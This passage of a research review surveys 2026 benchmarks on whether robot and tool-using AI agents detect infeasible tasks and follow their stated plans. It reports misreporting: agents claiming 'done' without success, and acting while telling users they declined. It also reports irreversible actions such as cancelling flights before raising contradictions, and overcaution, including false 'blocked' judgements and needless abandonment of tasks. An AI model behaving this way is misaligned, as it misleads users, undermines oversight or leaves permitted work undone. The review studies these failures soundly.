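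In the *offline* condition, the language model read the full description and returned a complete plan. In the *online* condition, it could look up the rules, inspect the current state and take one action at a time. The attempt ended if an action's preconditions were not met.

GPT-4o had the best offline result, solving 77.5% of the solvable tasks when prompted to reason in writing before planning. It also had the best online result, at 40%. The prompt accounts for some of this difference, since GPT-4o solved 57.5% offline when asked directly for a plan. But all four models tested did worse online than they did offline with direct prompting.

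The online condition is no harder in principle, because an agent could retrieve the full description with four tool calls, write a complete plan as the offline model does, and carry it out one action at a time. The limit on calls was high enough for this with every plan that succeeded offline. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to the agents.

The agents inspected the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and about two thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks ended with an unmet precondition. Too little checking cannot fully explain the gap, because the offline models could not check at all and still did better. The researchers think it more likely that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan, like a robot that picks up the milk before considering the fridge door. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment did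 not test it by including agents required to plan first.

The rules and models used limit how far the result generalizes. These agents got no second chance, whereas a household robot that finds a door stuck can often try something else. The researchers also deliberately used older models without extended reasoning, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families. A model trained to reason at length might work out a full plan before its first action.

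### Objects that are present but not ready

In those text tasks, an agent could get an accurate description of the current state by asking for it, but a household robot has to infer that state from camera images. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates household tasks in which an object may be present but unusable. A microwave may be occupied, a pan already used, or a cloth dirty, and the instruction doesn't mention it.

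The ADAPT module checks certain actions before the agent takes them. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, compares the current view with reference pictures of a usable object and an unusable one. If the object appears unusable, a language model suggests a remedy, such as waiting or washing, and the agent then resumes its original plan.

The researchers added the module to an existing agent called CAPEAM and tested it in unfamiliar rooms where objects were not ready. The success rate rose from 6.15% to 27.69%. When they replaced the module with rules that used the objects' true states from the simulator, the rate reached 46.15%. Recognising objects' states was therefore a large part of the problem, but more than half of the tasks failed even when the states were known. Poor high-level planning doesn't explain those failures, because the researchers gave CAPEAM the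 correct subgoals.

In one task, the agent had to heat an egg, but the microwave was occupied. CAPEAM without ADAPT kept repeating actions that could not work and failed after 797 steps. With ADAPT, it waited for the microwave and finished in 206 steps.

The researchers also tested SayCan and gave it information about which objects were visible. It completed 0.46% of tasks in familiar rooms and none in unfamiliar ones, counting tasks with and without unusable objects.

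Some of these preconditions are household customs rather than physical requirements. A robot can put a dirty cloth in a drawer, but the test counts this as a failure because a sensible person would wash the cloth first. The success rates therefore measure whether plans follow such customs as well as whether they are physically possible.

### Routes for different bodies

A route may be feasible for one body but not for another. *CapNav* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models take this into account. Each of 13 models received a video tour of an indoor space, a list of the places in it, and a description of a body. The bodies were an adult without a motor disability, a wheelchair user, a humanoid robot, a robot vacuum cleaner and a four-legged robot. The model had to say whether that body could make a given journey, propose a route, and explain any obstacle. Combining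 473 journeys with the five bodies gave 2,365 questions.

The score averages four measures: whether the model judged feasibility correctly, whether its route connected the right places, how much of the route the body could pass, and whether the model gave the right reason when it declined. The 13 models averaged 57.8 out of 100 for the adult and 39.1 for the humanoid, which cannot climb stairs and needs 90 centimetres of clearance. The adult's score is inflated because every journey was possible for the adult, so a model could judge feasibility correctly by always answering yes. Only 22% of the journeys were possible for the humanoid.

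Su and colleagues also examined 1,500 answers for errors. Only ten contradicted the description of the robot's body, and 191 overlooked a narrow door or another spatial limit. A model might correctly repeat that the robot needs 90 centimetres, yet fail to detect from the video that a doorway is narrower. The most common error, in 659 answers, was an invalid path, such as one connecting places that are not adjacent. Another 418 answers reported obstacles that did not exist.

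The task is hard for people too. Four volunteers averaged 60.6, and the best scored 74.8. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.2. Su and colleagues ran the models in November 2025, so newer ones may do better. Fine-tuning a smaller model on more examples raised its score from 45.3 to 55.2, but the model then often reported that passable narrow spaces were blocked, which would make a robot refuse steps it could carry out.

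### Losing track of the body

A good route doesn't help a robot that cannot tell where it is. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vision-language models on this problem. Each model received the view from a simulated humanoid's camera and a short text history. Every half second, it chose a movement and its size, such as turning by a certain angle or sitting at a certain height. Separate software produced the movement and the simulator kept the body from falling, which removed muscle control and balance as causes of failure. Walls could still block the body, and furniture moved when struck.

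The test had 1,218 episodes in 41 simulated houses. In each episode, the model had to find an object and go to it, and in 597 episodes it also had to sit on the object. To pass a stage, the model had to meet a physical criterion and detect that it had done so.

| Model | Found the object | Reached it | Sat on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 64.9% | 42.4% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.1% | 28.7% | 11.1% |
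| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4.8 | 32.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% |

The first two columns cover all the episodes, and the last covers only those that required sitting. Gemini 3.1 had the best score at every stage, and four of the nine models sat down successfully in at most 0.2% of episodes.

Models usually recognised the object once it came into view, but they often failed to recognise that they had reached it. GPT-5.5 came within 20 centimetres of the object in 27.7% of episodes, but it stopped there in only half of those. Across all nine models, Siyao and colleagues analysed 3,706 failed approaches to an object that the model had already found. In 30% of these, the model stopped too early and declared that it had arrived. In 20% it reached the object and kept going, and in 14% it repeatedly tried to walk through an obstacle.

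Sitting requires a seat directly behind the body. In 513 episodes, a model reached the seat but failed to sit on it. In 58% of these, the command was sound, but the model was wrong about where the body was and lowered it where there was nothing to sit on.

The design of the test contributed to this. The models received no joint or touch signals, so they had to infer a collision from the next image. A robot with those sensors could give its model better information. The results therefore show only that these models track a body poorly through a camera.

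A second check used a short prompt before each movement to test whether the proposed action suited the current view, for example whether there was room to walk forward. In a trial of 100 episodes with Gemma 4, removing this check reduced the share of objects reached from 27% to 2%, and the model no longer managed to sit down.

### What newer systems can and cannot do

*Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, November 2026) tested 13 newer systems on simulated robot tasks. Eight were vision-language models that chose each motion and its size while a controller carried it out. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 13 of 60 tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol completed nine. No system made any progress on 27 of the 59 tasks that all of them attempted.

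Sol still tried to grasp objects it could not reach in a variation of the test that let it use ready-made skills for grasping and placing named objects. It had to bring each object within reach before using these skills, but 30 of its 52 attempts to grasp a named object were aimed at something out of reach.

As in the study by Huang and colleagues, a plan can fail even when its steps run. One model, Jev, completed 95% of the motions it started, but its only success was a task whose goal was already met at the start. Sol achieved nine goals despite completing only 71% of its motion commands.

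Models also often output "done" when they had not achieved the goal. Of the 279 episodes that ended with "done", only 41 had achieved the goal, and 196 had earned no credit.

These results seem hard to reconcile with what robots have done outside simulators. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which robots controlled by π0.5, a *vision-language-action model*, cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. Such a model turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements. When Zhou and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for the simulated robot, it completed three of 59 tasks.

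Cleaning a kitchen takes many steps, but the robot can usually see what needs doing next. Zhou and colleagues chose tasks in which the current view is often not enough to decide the next step. In one, the robot must compare a room with its earlier state and deliver the object that changed. In another, it must turn a cutting board to fit a narrow slot. SayCan also had easier conditions when it reached its 74% success rate in 2022, since its robot had trained in that same mock kitchen and handled 15 common objects. It carried out all the single-skill instructions but fewer than half of the longest ones.

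Success also depends on how much of the physical work the model has to direct. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 35 simulated laboratory experiments, such as measuring the concentration of an acid. The agents had to choose a method, operate the equipment with a robot arm and read the instruments. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded 41.4% of the time.

For five of the experiments, Gao and colleagues had the simulator perform every physical operation. Three agents' success rates then rose from at most 20% to at least 70%. Telling the agents which method to use did not help any of them, so they seem to have failed at controlling the arm rather than at choosing a method. Exact depth measurements and software that steered the arm around obstacles changed success rates by at most ten percentage points.

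In HumanCLAW, the models failed even though separate software controlled how the body walked, turned or sat, but the model still had to put the body in the right place. When EmbodiedLab's simulator performed whole operations, it handled the positioning too. In both tests, then, much of the difficulty lay in getting the body into position to carry out a step the model had named.

### Instructions that a robot should decline

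A robot may also receive an instruction that no plan can satisfy. SayCan's rule has no good answer to this. It always selects the skill with the highest product, even if every product is low, and it stops only when "done" wins. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) sets out eight kinds of instruction that a robot should not simply carry out. Five of them are easy to illustrate in the kitchen, for a robot with only a camera and a gripper:

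| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing object | "Bring me the milk", when there is none |
| Physically impossible | "Put the fridge in the drawer" |
| Missing capability | "Check whether the milk smells sour" |
| Contradictory | "Put the milk in the fridge without opening it" |
| False premise | "Close the fridge", when it is already closed |

The right response depends on why the robot cannot carry out the step. A robot asked to close a fridge that is already closed can report that nothing needs doing, while one asked to smell the milk should say that it cannot smell.

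Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues wrote 50 text tasks, ten of which were impossible. In one, they had removed the only truck in the destination city. The models recognised that a task was impossible in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. One easy task, in which neither gripper could ever pick up a ball, accounted for 13 of the 22 correct answers given offline. When agents acted step by step and missed the problem, about nine in ten attempts ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold. The models called a solvable task impossible in only one of 1,440 attempts.

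Vision-language-action models face a further difficulty because they respond with movement. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) tests them with instructions that contradict themselves, conflict with the scene or require something physically impossible. The models often kept moving towards the original target, and their early movements closely resembled those for a normal task. The test examines movement because failure alone doesn't show whether a robot declined an impossible task or attempted it, for example by reaching for an object and missing.

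Some instructions seem reasonable, and the robot has to search before it can tell that they are impossible. If a user asks for a plate from the kitchen, the robot cannot tell from one glance that the kitchen has no plates. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a robot must explore the named area and answer "not found" only if the object is absent. Simply adding that answer to the robot's possible actions can make it give up too soon, even when the object is there.

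## Do tool-using agents notice when a task cannot be done?

An agent that works only with software can often recognize an impossible task more easily than a robot searching a kitchen can, because the harness gives its model a list of tools. If a user asks it to pay a bill and no tool on the list can move money, the model could detect the problem before it starts. Researchers have found that agents are much better at noticing such problems than at stopping once they notice them.

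### Removing the tools that a task needs

Testing whether agents notice that a task cannot be done requires tasks that are certainly impossible. Removing a tool at random doesn't guarantee this, since the agent may complete the task with another. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents FeasiGen, a method that works out what a task requires from the runs of agents that succeed at it.

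Suppose the task is to pay this month's electricity bill, and three agents succeed in different ways:

| Agent | Tools it used |
|---|---|
| First | Look up bill, make payment |
| Second | Look up bill, check balance, make payment |
| Third | Search email, make payment |

The payment tool was the only tool that all three successful agents used. FeasiGen removes it, so a new agent can still find the bill and check the balance but can't pay. If *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ are the sets of tools that the successful agents used, FeasiGen removes their intersection, *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ *S*₃.

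Cheng and colleagues used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 for the successful runs. They started with 2,327 tasks from four existing test sets, one of which simulates customer service for shops and airlines. They kept the tasks that all three models solved with at least one tool in common, which gave them 1,036 impossible tasks.

They then measured how often nine models failed to stop:

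False continue rate = impossible tasks on which the agent continued / all impossible tasks

Averaged over the four test sets, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of continuing, 23.5%, and the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B had the highest, 73.9%. The customer-service tasks were the hardest, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 99.1% of them. Models used two to five times as many tokens when they continued as when they stopped.

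Neither larger size nor reasoning reliably helped. The largest Llama 3.1 model continued more often than a version less than a fifth of its size. Turning on reasoning lowered the rate by 14.6 percentage points for two Qwen3.5 models but raised it by 4.7 points for the largest. Without reasoning, models would simply say that they lacked the tool, but with it they tended to suggest outside services the user could try.

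### What counts as continuing

The false continue rate should be interpreted carefully, because a model that suggests an outside service may be helping the user. The rate could also include tasks that the agent can still do another way. Two people checked 283 of the impossible tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible. Of the 15 exceptions, eight still had an equivalent tool. For example, FeasiGen had removed a dictionary but left an encyclopedia and a search engine. In two other exceptions, the request already contained the information that the missing tool would have fetched. Such errors could account for at most about five of the 23.5 percentage points in GPT-5.5's false continue rate.

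The system prompt instructed every agent to check before starting whether the available tools were sufficient, and to reply with "STOP" and a reason if they weren't. It also instructed them not to substitute their own knowledge for a missing tool. An agent that correctly defined a word without its dictionary tool would therefore count as failing, just like one that invented a payment receipt.

Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a model had continued, and in 91 of them the model gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They describe such cases as correct completions and suspect that the models had memorised answers from public test sets. However, the number of "correct completions" they list for each model equals the number of times it continued, so the figures do not show how many answers were right.

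Users rarely ask an agent to check whether a task is feasible before starting it. Without that instruction, the agents might have continued with impossible tasks more often. The rates therefore measure how well models follow an instruction to look for missing tools, and they can't be read as failure rates in ordinary use.

### Splitting the planner from the executor

Cheng and colleagues also tested eight pairs of models that divided the work. In each pair, a planner broke the task into steps and identified the abilities those steps required, and an executor made the tool calls.

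| Model | False continue rate alone | False continue rate as planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |

The ranges cover different executors. The nine single models average 49.4% and the eight pairs 11.9%. The paper's introduction reports an average fall from 54.6% to 17.5%, but those are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone and for the pair in which GPT-5.5 planned for it.

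Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner notices a missing tool because it must work out what the task requires before the executor acts. This is plausible, since changing the planner affected the results far more than changing the executor. But the two models that continued most often when working alone also stopped most often as planners, which could also happen if planning made them too quick to stop. The experiment can't rule this out because the researchers ran the pairs only on impossible tasks. To calculate the pairs' combined score, they used each executor's success rate on possible tasks when it worked alone. They didn't measure how often the planners would wrongly stop on a possible task, such as paying a bill when the payment tool was available.

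### Why a test must include possible tasks

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in a pair differ by one change to the request, the tools or the simulated environment. The agent should carry out one of them, and should decline the other or ask for clarification. Using both kinds of task exposes an agent that answers "STOP" to everything, which would have a false continue rate of zero. It also penalises an agent for continuing when it should stop, which a test that counts only completed tasks never does.

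An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses. An agent that ignores the task and acts with probability *p* gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

Across 17 models, the average score was 45.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but they failed in different ways. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and held back correctly on 65.4% of those it shouldn't have. Opus acted correctly on 76.5% and held back correctly on 79.0%. A company choosing between them would need both numbers, since Gemini is more likely to do something it shouldn't and Opus is more likely to leave work undone.

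Missing tools were the easiest of the eight kinds of problem, with an average score of 67%. The hardest, at 28%, was conflicting evidence, such as a file labelled 2024 that an official register dates to 2025. FeasiGen therefore tests agents on a kind of obstacle they detect comparatively well.

Some obstacles appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent went ahead after a tool result had revealed the problem. Noticing a problem late matters because some actions are hard to undo. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6% of all runs where the agent should not have acted, it took the action and then told the user that it had declined. This is the reverse of a false action claim, and it could do more damage because the user has no reason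 to look for anything to fix.

### Identifying a blocker and responding to it

A tool result that reveals a problem doesn't prove that the model noticed it. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen and colleagues score whether an agent notices a problem separately from how it responds. They made blocked versions of feasible tasks from two test sets, one of command-line work and one of simulated retail customer service. Some versions lacked a prerequisite, and some had conflicting or insufficient requirements. Others were traps, in which the agent could discover the obstacle only by starting work, for example by opening an order and finding that it belonged to somebody else.

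Each blocked task has four levels of success. Here they are for the request to recover eleven records when only five ever existed:

| Level | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | Identify the blocker | The agent notes that only five records existed |
| M1 | Don't fabricate a result | It doesn't invent six more |
| M2 | Formally abandon the task | It writes a file declaring the task infeasible |
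| M3 | Give the correct reason | The file explains that six records never existed |

A correct response meets all four requirements, and the agent must have written the file itself. Chen and colleagues added the last condition because a harness can write the file instead. In one trial, the harness alone wrote valid files for 53 of 64 blocked tasks. A user might be happy with those files, but they don't show how the agent itself behaved.

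Before any attempt to improve it, an agent running on GPT-5.5 identified the blocker in 54 of 64 command-line tasks (84.4%). It responded correctly in only 26 (40.6%), even though the harness gave it a standard way to abandon a task.

The gap of 28 tasks is large enough to matter, but it mixes several faults. In some of these tasks, the agent may have understood the problem and carried on anyway. An agent that stopped but gave the wrong reason would also be marked as failing. In other tasks, the agent may not have realized that the task was impossible. It was credited with identifying the blocker if fixed rules detected certain cues in the record of its run, and a model can mention a fact without concluding that the task can't be done.

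An experiment with a broken search tool more cleanly isolates the decision to stop. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents questions that required two facts, and eight actions to search for them and answer. In some runs, every search returned a paragraph from an unrelated question. The researchers had each result judged, usually by asking the model on a separate copy of the conversation so that being asked couldn't influence the agent's next action.

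Models called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents tested went on to answer in at most 7% of cases, and otherwise generally kept searching until they ran out of actions. A model could often answer from memory. Of 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one when left alone, but got 114 right when the researchers forced it to answer after the fifth useless result.

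The tool recovered in other runs, so continuing to search would have made sense if the model expected that to happen again. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked the smaller models how likely they were to succeed if they continued and if they answered at once. Llama 3.1 8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. Its behaviour followed neither its stated expectations nor its verdicts on the results.

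### Using tools that the task doesn't need

An agent can also judge correctly that it needs no tool and call one anyway. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks required tools, some required none, and some mixed the two. A mixed task might ask for the capital of France, which the model can answer without a tool, and today's weather there, which it has to look up.

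Each model faced the tasks in two ways. In the first, it could not carry out the task and had to name the tools it would need. In the second, it worked normally and the researchers recorded which tools it called. Both scores compare the model's set of tools *X* with the required set *T*:

*J*(*X*, *T*) = |*X* ∩ *T*| / |*X* ∪ *T*|

The score is the number of tools both required and used, divided by the number either required or used. If a model looks up both the weather and the capital when only one of those tools was required, it scores 1/2. If a task needs no tools, the model scores 1 for using none and 0 for using any.

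| Tasks | GPT-5.5: named / used | Qwen3-Max: named / used |
|---|---|---|
| Tools required | 98 / 94 | 99 / 96 |
| Mixed | 86 / 50 | 51 / 55 |
| No tools required | 68 / 33 | 13 / 19 |

(The scores are averages, multiplied by 100.)

The last row shows that Qwen3-Max named tools almost regardless of need. GPT-5.5 judged the need for tools better but often failed to act on its judgement. In 45% of the tasks that required no tools, it correctly answered in one test that none was needed and called a tool in the other. A test limited to the first row would have made both models appear to understand when to use tools.

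Unnecessary calls are a milder fault than continuing with an impossible task. Qwen3-Max still got 96% of the no-tool tasks right, and it can be prudent for an agent to look up a fact it probably knows. The opposite error can mislead the user, for example when an agent skips the weather service and makes up a forecast. On tasks that required tools, Qwen3-235B without reasoning named the right tools but used the wrong ones, or none, 44% of the time. A reasoning version did so only 4% of the time. Reasoning did not help in the same way on tasks that needed no tools. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became better at saying that no tool was needed but made unnecessary calls even more often.

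### Instructions, rules and a search for better harnesses

If models already recognise that a tool is failing, more information may not change what they do. When Zhang and colleagues told models how many actions they had, the smaller ones waited until the last action to answer. When the researchers doubled the limit from eight actions to sixteen, these models answered on the sixteenth and gained nothing from the extra searches. Showing the models a running count of useless results didn't make them stop when the count was high. When the researchers explicitly told the models to answer after five useless results in a row, only two of the four open-weight models followed the instruction, and only in part.

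Having the harness enforce the rule worked better. After the model had judged five results in a row useless, the harness removed every option except answering. This raised success with the broken tool for every model. Even Claude Sonnet 5, the only model that stopped partly because of the evidence without help, improved from 40% to 51%. A limit of five suited an experiment in which a failing tool recovered after at most three bad results. With a tool that took longer to recover, the rule could make an agent give up just before the search began to work.

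Chen and colleagues automated the search for a better harness. A second model read the records of the agent's runs and proposed changes to the harness, including its prompts, checks and stopping rules. Each search ran for eight rounds of three proposals and kept the best harness found so far. The agent's own model stayed the same. One search rewarded only correct responses to blocked tasks, while the other also rewarded solving possible ones.

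| Tasks and reward | Blocked tasks handled correctly | Possible tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Command line, blocked tasks only | 45% → 94% | Not part of the search |
| Command line, both | 53% → 77% | 56% → 72% |
| Retail, blocked tasks only | 42% → 61% | Not part of the search |
| Retail, both | 41% → 52% | 41% → 63% |

In the command-line search that rewarded both, most of the gain came in the first round, when the second model rewrote the prompt so that the agent had to check whether the task was feasible before finishing, instead of doing a general self-check.

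These results come from the same tasks that the search used to choose a harness, so they may partly reflect luck or changes that suit only those tasks. On 32 new blocked retail tasks, the harness rewarded only for abstaining responded correctly to eight, as many as the original. It also solved nine of 32 new possible tasks, compared with the original's 19. The harness rewarded for both abstaining and solving possible tasks solved 19 possible tasks and responded correctly to ten blocked ones, but with one run per task, two extra successes are weak evidence of improvement. The researchers have no such comparison for new blocked command-line tasks.

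The agent abandoned none of those 32 possible tasks under any of the three harnesses, so the fall from 19 to nine came from failed attempts rather than over-refusal. The results don't show why the attempts failed, and a count of needless refusals would not have detected the drop. Over-refusal did appear on possible command-line tasks, though on a small scale. The agent abandoned 4.4% of them under the harness rewarded only for abstaining, compared with 0.7% under the harness rewarded for both.

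Traps, which required the agent to start work, discover the obstacle and then change course, remained difficult under every harness. The agent handled none of the 11 traps among the new retail tasks correctly.

Asking the agent once to reconsider worked better on retail tasks from the search set. It corrected 58% of the agent's wrong judgements about feasibility and made 2.5% of the right ones wrong, although the agent may have gathered more evidence before answering again. When the agent had correctly judged a task to be possible, asking it to reconsider led it to abandon the task 3.5% of the time.

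## When a plan is feasible, does the agent carry it out as stated?

An agent that could carry out every step of its plan may still do something else, and sometimes it should. For example, if it planned to add a reminder but finds it already in the calendar, it can reasonably skip that step.

Philosophers and computer scientists have asked when it makes sense to give up an intention. Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that intentions are useful because people don't constantly reconsider them. Someone who has settled on a meeting at nine can plan the rest of the morning around it, and so can the other attendees. In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed a similar rule for artificial agents. An agent that adopts a goal for a reason keeps the goal until it believes that the goal has been achieved, that the goal can never be achieved, or that the reason no longer holds. For example,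 it may stop trying to book a meeting room once it has one, or once it learns that every room is taken or that the meeting has been cancelled.

An agent can also keep its goal but change the steps. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that plans are resources people draw on as they act, not specifications that control what they do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich see some support for this in the coding agents they studied, which abandoned about a quarter of their stated steps. People were no more likely to intervene later when an agent had departed from its plan than when it had followed it.

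Some steps in a plan matter to the user in their own right. If an agent says it will back up a folder before emptying it, the user is relying on both the backup and the order.

### How often agents keep to the order of their plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on simulated household tasks, bug fixes in real software, and two sets of web tasks. Each model wrote a plan, and the harness put it in the prompt of an agent that chose one action at a time and was not forced to follow the plan.

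A program with fixed rules then compared the plan with the log. It dropped any lines of the plan that named no action and looked for an action in the log to match each remaining step. The agent counted as following its plan only if every step had a match and the matches came in the stated order. Extra actions in between did not count against it. In one household task, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. The agent visited two countertops before it took a mug, which the rules allowed. It would have failed if it had skipped the cleaning, even if the mug was already clean.

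| Runs that kept to the plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

(The abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three rows, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1%.)

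Agents broke longer plans more often. On household tasks, they fully followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some of this drop is expected, because one skipped step breaks a plan and longer plans have more steps to skip. An agent with an 80% chance of following each step would fully follow 33% of five-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans, which is close to DeepSeek's results. The other two models' rates fell faster than a constant chance per step would predict. Those models may lose track of longer plans, or the tasks that need longer plans may be harder.

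The percentages are rough, because people disagree about what counts as following a plan. Two people judged 100 of the household runs and gave the same verdict on 71, a kappa of only 0.35. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Neither the people nor the program judged whether a departure from the plan was sensible.

### Making the harness enforce the plan

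Oota and colleagues also built four harnesses that gave the agent less freedom. One followed a fixed plan to the end, and another let the model revise the remaining steps after each result. A third split the task into subtasks and handed them to separate workers. The last, called Search, wrote several plans, usually three or four, ran each from a fresh start, and had a model judge choose the best run. These are the success rates for DeepSeek:

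| Harness | Household tasks | Bug fixes | Web tasks (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Plan in the prompt, not enforced | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Fixed plan | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Plan revised after each step | 63.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| Subtasks for separate workers | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
| Search | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% |
| Model chooses among the four | 72.1% | 41.5% | 46.0% |

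The paper's main claim is that enforcing the plan's structure raises success from 48% to 92% on household tasks and from 36% to 44% on bug fixes. But the 92% comes from Search, which gets several attempts at each task. To test whether the extra attempts explain the gain, the researchers gave the agent without a plan three attempts and the same judge. Search still did better, by 12 to 38 percentage points on household tasks and 15 to 23 on WebArena, depending on the model. Search therefore has some advantage beyond repetition, but it works only where the harness can reset the environment, such as in a simulated kitchen or a copy of some code, and not for a task that sends emails.

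The fixed plan is the closest test of whether sticking to a plan helps. It improved DeepSeek's results on household tasks by less than eight points, made little difference to bug fixes, and lowered its success on WebArena by ten points. Gemma improved much more on household tasks, from 15.3% to 51.5%. A fixed plan may help most when an agent is bad at choosing its own next step, and it can do harm when a website differs from what the plan assumed.

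Enforcing the order also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes. Under the fixed-plan harness, the models completed every step in only 54–73% of household tasks before reaching the action limit.

Reading the plan gave little indication of whether it would work. A model judge scored the household plans from 0 to 3 without seeing the outcomes, and the correlation between its scores and success never exceeded 0.18. The models' choices of harness also did no better than assigning the same mix of harnesses to tasks at random.

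In those experiments the model wrote the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which coding agents either received a plan as an instruction or had none. A standard plan helped them fix more bugs, and periodic reminders of it reduced departures and could raise success further. Agents given a poor plan did worse than agents with none, so following a plan more closely helps only if the plan is good.

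### Commitments in a long game

Most of those tasks were short. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) had agents play full games of Civilization VI, a strategy game that can last more than 300 turns. The agents kept a diary in which they had to write concrete plans for the next five to ten turns. Typical entries were "Found second city" and "Check victory progress".

The researchers took 142 such commitments from 13 games and checked whether the agent had carried them out within ten turns:

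score = (number carried out + ½ × number partly carried out) / total

An agent that carries out five of ten commitments and part of two others scores 60%. The three model families with enough data, represented by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored between 48.2% and 65.8%. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the data don't establish which is best. A language model identified and labelled the commitments, and its labels matched a researcher's on 92 of the 100 commitments both checked.

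Delay explains only a little of the shortfall. Across the models, the score rose from 57.7% after ten turns to 63.4% after twenty, so at turn twenty agents still had not done most of what they had missed by turn ten.

Some of the unmet commitments may have been reasonable to drop, for instance because a rival had taken the site for the second city or an attack had made defence more urgent. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't separate poor follow-through from sensible replanning.

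Failing to check victory progress is harder to excuse, since the check takes one tool call and the tool is always available. The agents' instructions advised them to check every 20 turns, but they did so only every 30 to 75. In eight of 20 defeats, the agent didn't check in the last 20 turns, when doing so would have shown that a rival was close to winning. Cohen and Levesque's three reasons for giving up a goal don't seem to apply here, since the agents could have made the check, hadn't just made it, and still had a use for the answer. It is unknown whether checking would have saved them from defeat.

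### When the stated action and the real one match

In auctions, language models have closely followed their stated plans. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had models bid in auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Before each bid, the model wrote a plan, typically 68 words long. When the plan named a dollar amount, the correlation between that amount and the actual bid was 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the model. Plans also indicated whether the model would bid below, at or above what the item was worth to it, and the bid matched in 83–98% of cases.

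These were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so greater ability can't be why they did better than the Civilization players. Their task was much easier to follow through on. The model wrote its plan and its bid in the same reply, so nothing could change in between and the model had nothing to remember. The plan covered a single action that was certain to be available, and if it gave an amount, the model only had to repeat it. In Civilization, a model that commits to founding a city has to keep to that plan through many tool calls, competing tasks and news about its opponents.

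The models bid as they had planned, but their most common plan was mistaken. That plan was to keep a profit by bidding slightly less than the item was worth to them, which would make sense if winners paid their own bids. In this kind of auction, the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, because a lower bid can lose the auction but can't reduce the price you pay.

The reasons in a plan were less informative about the actual bid than the planned amount was. When Zhu and colleagues explained in the prompt that a bid determines whether you win, not what you pay, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, but the plans showed no more signs of understanding the rule. When they asked the models to consider the worst case, the share of plans mentioning it rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids did not clearly improve.

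Even within a single reply, a model can work out the right action and then choose another. Schmied and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, call this the *knowing-doing gap*. They had Gemma 2 27B use the upper confidence bound (UCB) method to choose repeatedly among actions with unknown rewards. UCB scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for rarely tried actions, and the agent should take the action with the highest score.

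The researchers measured "knowing" by comparing the model's calculated scores with the correct ones, and "doing" by which action it took. They counted a choice as greedy if the model took the best action it had already tried when an untried one scored higher. Unlike in the auctions, the model had to apply a rule to its own calculations instead of repeating an amount it had already settled on. The result resembles Li and colleagues' finding that models recognised that a task needed no tool and called one anyway.

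### Agreeing to one method and using another

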